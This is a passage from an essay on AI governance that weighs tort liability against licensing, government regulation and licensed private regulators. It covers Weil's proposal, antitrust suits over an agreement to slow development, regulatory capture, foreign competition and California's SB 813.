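Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argued that tort law should play an important but secondary role. By Weil's account, they want it mainly to fill gaps until governments introduce serious regulation. They doubt that damages can deal with very large harms, and worry that courts move slowly, that irrational developers would ignore the threat of liability, and that strict liability might discourage innovation.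 Their view is compatible with every step of the argument, as long as the last step allows lawsuits as well as regulation.

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't make developers account for catastrophic tail risks, but he thinks punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance would make them bear most of the risk they create. His best argument is that developers who expect to pay for whatever goes wrong have a reason to look for better safety methods. Regulators can require established practices, but they can't order a developer to discover new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

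A strict licensing system could create the same incentive, though. If a developer can't release a model until it has shown that the model is safe, billions of dollars in sales depend on finding a way to show it. Drug companies run expensive trials for this reason. With AI, it is hard to decide what evidence would be good enough, and perhaps no developer could supply it.

Weil also argues that a developer facing full liability would adopt any precaution that clearly passed a cost-benefit test, so rules that require such precautions add little. This holds for the middle row of the earlier table. In the other rows, it holds only if there are enough near misses for his punitive damages to work. By his own argument, then, regulators are still responsible for the dangers that would arrive without warning.

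He also thinks governments may have to regulate open models directly, help developers defend themselves against foreign spies, and pay for safety research. He suggests that slowing a race between developers may require exempting them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that harm consumers.

That last problem has already reached the courts. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to give customers a less valuable product (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the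 case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and doesn't mean the subscribers will win.

The antitrust problem is a reason for government action unrelated to setting the right price. If each developer would slow down only if its rivals did, and antitrust law keeps them from agreeing to do so, then a government has to set a common limit or at least permit the agreement. In the essay that started the discussion, Amodei acknowledged that it would help if the US government mediated or enabled cooperation.

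### Would regulators do any better?

Some critics accept all the argument's claims about markets but deny that regulators would do better. They point out that officials have no more experience of AI catastrophes than insurers do. A government that set a maximum acceptable risk of one in a million would need to distinguish that risk from one in a thousand, and no test can do that yet.

Regulators have an advantage over insurers because they can order some precautions without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe. An insurer has to set a premium, but an official can require developers to keep their test systems off the open internet as long as the precaution is cheap and plainly useful. Not knowing the probability becomes a serious objection when the precautions are expensive. A pause that cost $100 billion would be a bargain if it removed a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, but poor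 value if the chance were one in a trillion.

Nuclear power shows how excessive caution can do harm. Weil blames American regulation, especially after a 1974 reorganization, for stifling nuclear energy almost entirely, although nuclear plants proved much safer than coal or gas. Other causes, including high construction costs and public fear after Three Mile Island, make it hard to say how much of the decline regulators caused. But if they did keep coal plants running longer, some of their caution led to deaths.

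Regulated companies may also gain control of the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem called regulatory capture. AI companies could persuade lawmakers to weaken the rules. Colorado, for example, replaced its 2024 AI law with lighter disclosure rules because of industry pressure and legal challenges, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026). The leading developers could also support rules so expensive that new competitors couldn't afford to follow them.

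It's hard to tell from the outside why a developer asks for rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of both companies renewed their calls for tighter controls and pointed to models they had voluntarily held back. A company that expects to be careful anyway benefits when the law makes its rivals careful too, and so does the public. But the same law could also protect that company from competition. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue reduce this risk because they exempt small companies.

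A national regulator can't control foreign developers either, except by keeping them out of its market. The founder in the earlier example had a 60% chance of beating his rival, and put the risk of extinction at 5% if he won and 10% if he lost, or 7% overall. Suppose the rival is abroad, and a domestic safety law reduces the risk if the founder wins to 3%. If the law also slows him down enough to cut his chance of winning to 40%, the overall risk rises to 7.2%. If his chance of winning falls only to 50%, the overall risk falls to 6.5%. So the objection depends on how large a lead the regulated companies have, and on whether the foreign developer is more dangerous. Strict liability would slow domestic developers too, as Weil acknowledges, and he suggests a treaty in which countries enforce each other's judgments. A treaty on safety rules would face the same political difficulties.

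These objections show that regulation could fail or make matters worse. They give weaker support for leaving the market alone, because the market barely responds to extinction risk. A regulator that is often wrong can still do better, unless its mistakes speed up a more dangerous rival or lead people to think the problem has been dealt with.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compromise called regulatory markets. A government would decide how much risk to allow and license private organizations to keep developers within that limit. Each developer would have to hire one of these organizations and follow its rules. The organizations would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's target. They could pay for technical experts, and they could change their rules faster than a legislature can.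 Supporters accept that an unregulated market fails but deny that the government must write the detailed rules itself.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a voluntary version. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. To encourage developers to take part, the bill would have given those with certified models a defense against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

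Such a defense would remove liability where it works best. A developer can't pay for most of a $10 trillion accident with or without a certificate, so the certificate changes little in that case. But a developer could pay for a $1 billion accident, and the defense would take away much of its reason to do more to prevent one than the certifier required. The defense might also block the lawsuits over near misses that Weil's plan depends on. It makes sense only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of damages it replaces.

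Developers would also choose and pay the organization that judges them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such lax judging by taking away the licences of organizations that allow too much risk. Officials could compare the accident records of each organization's clients for common harms, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a lax organization could look as good as a strict one for decades. The government would therefore still need its own technical staff to inspect these organizations.
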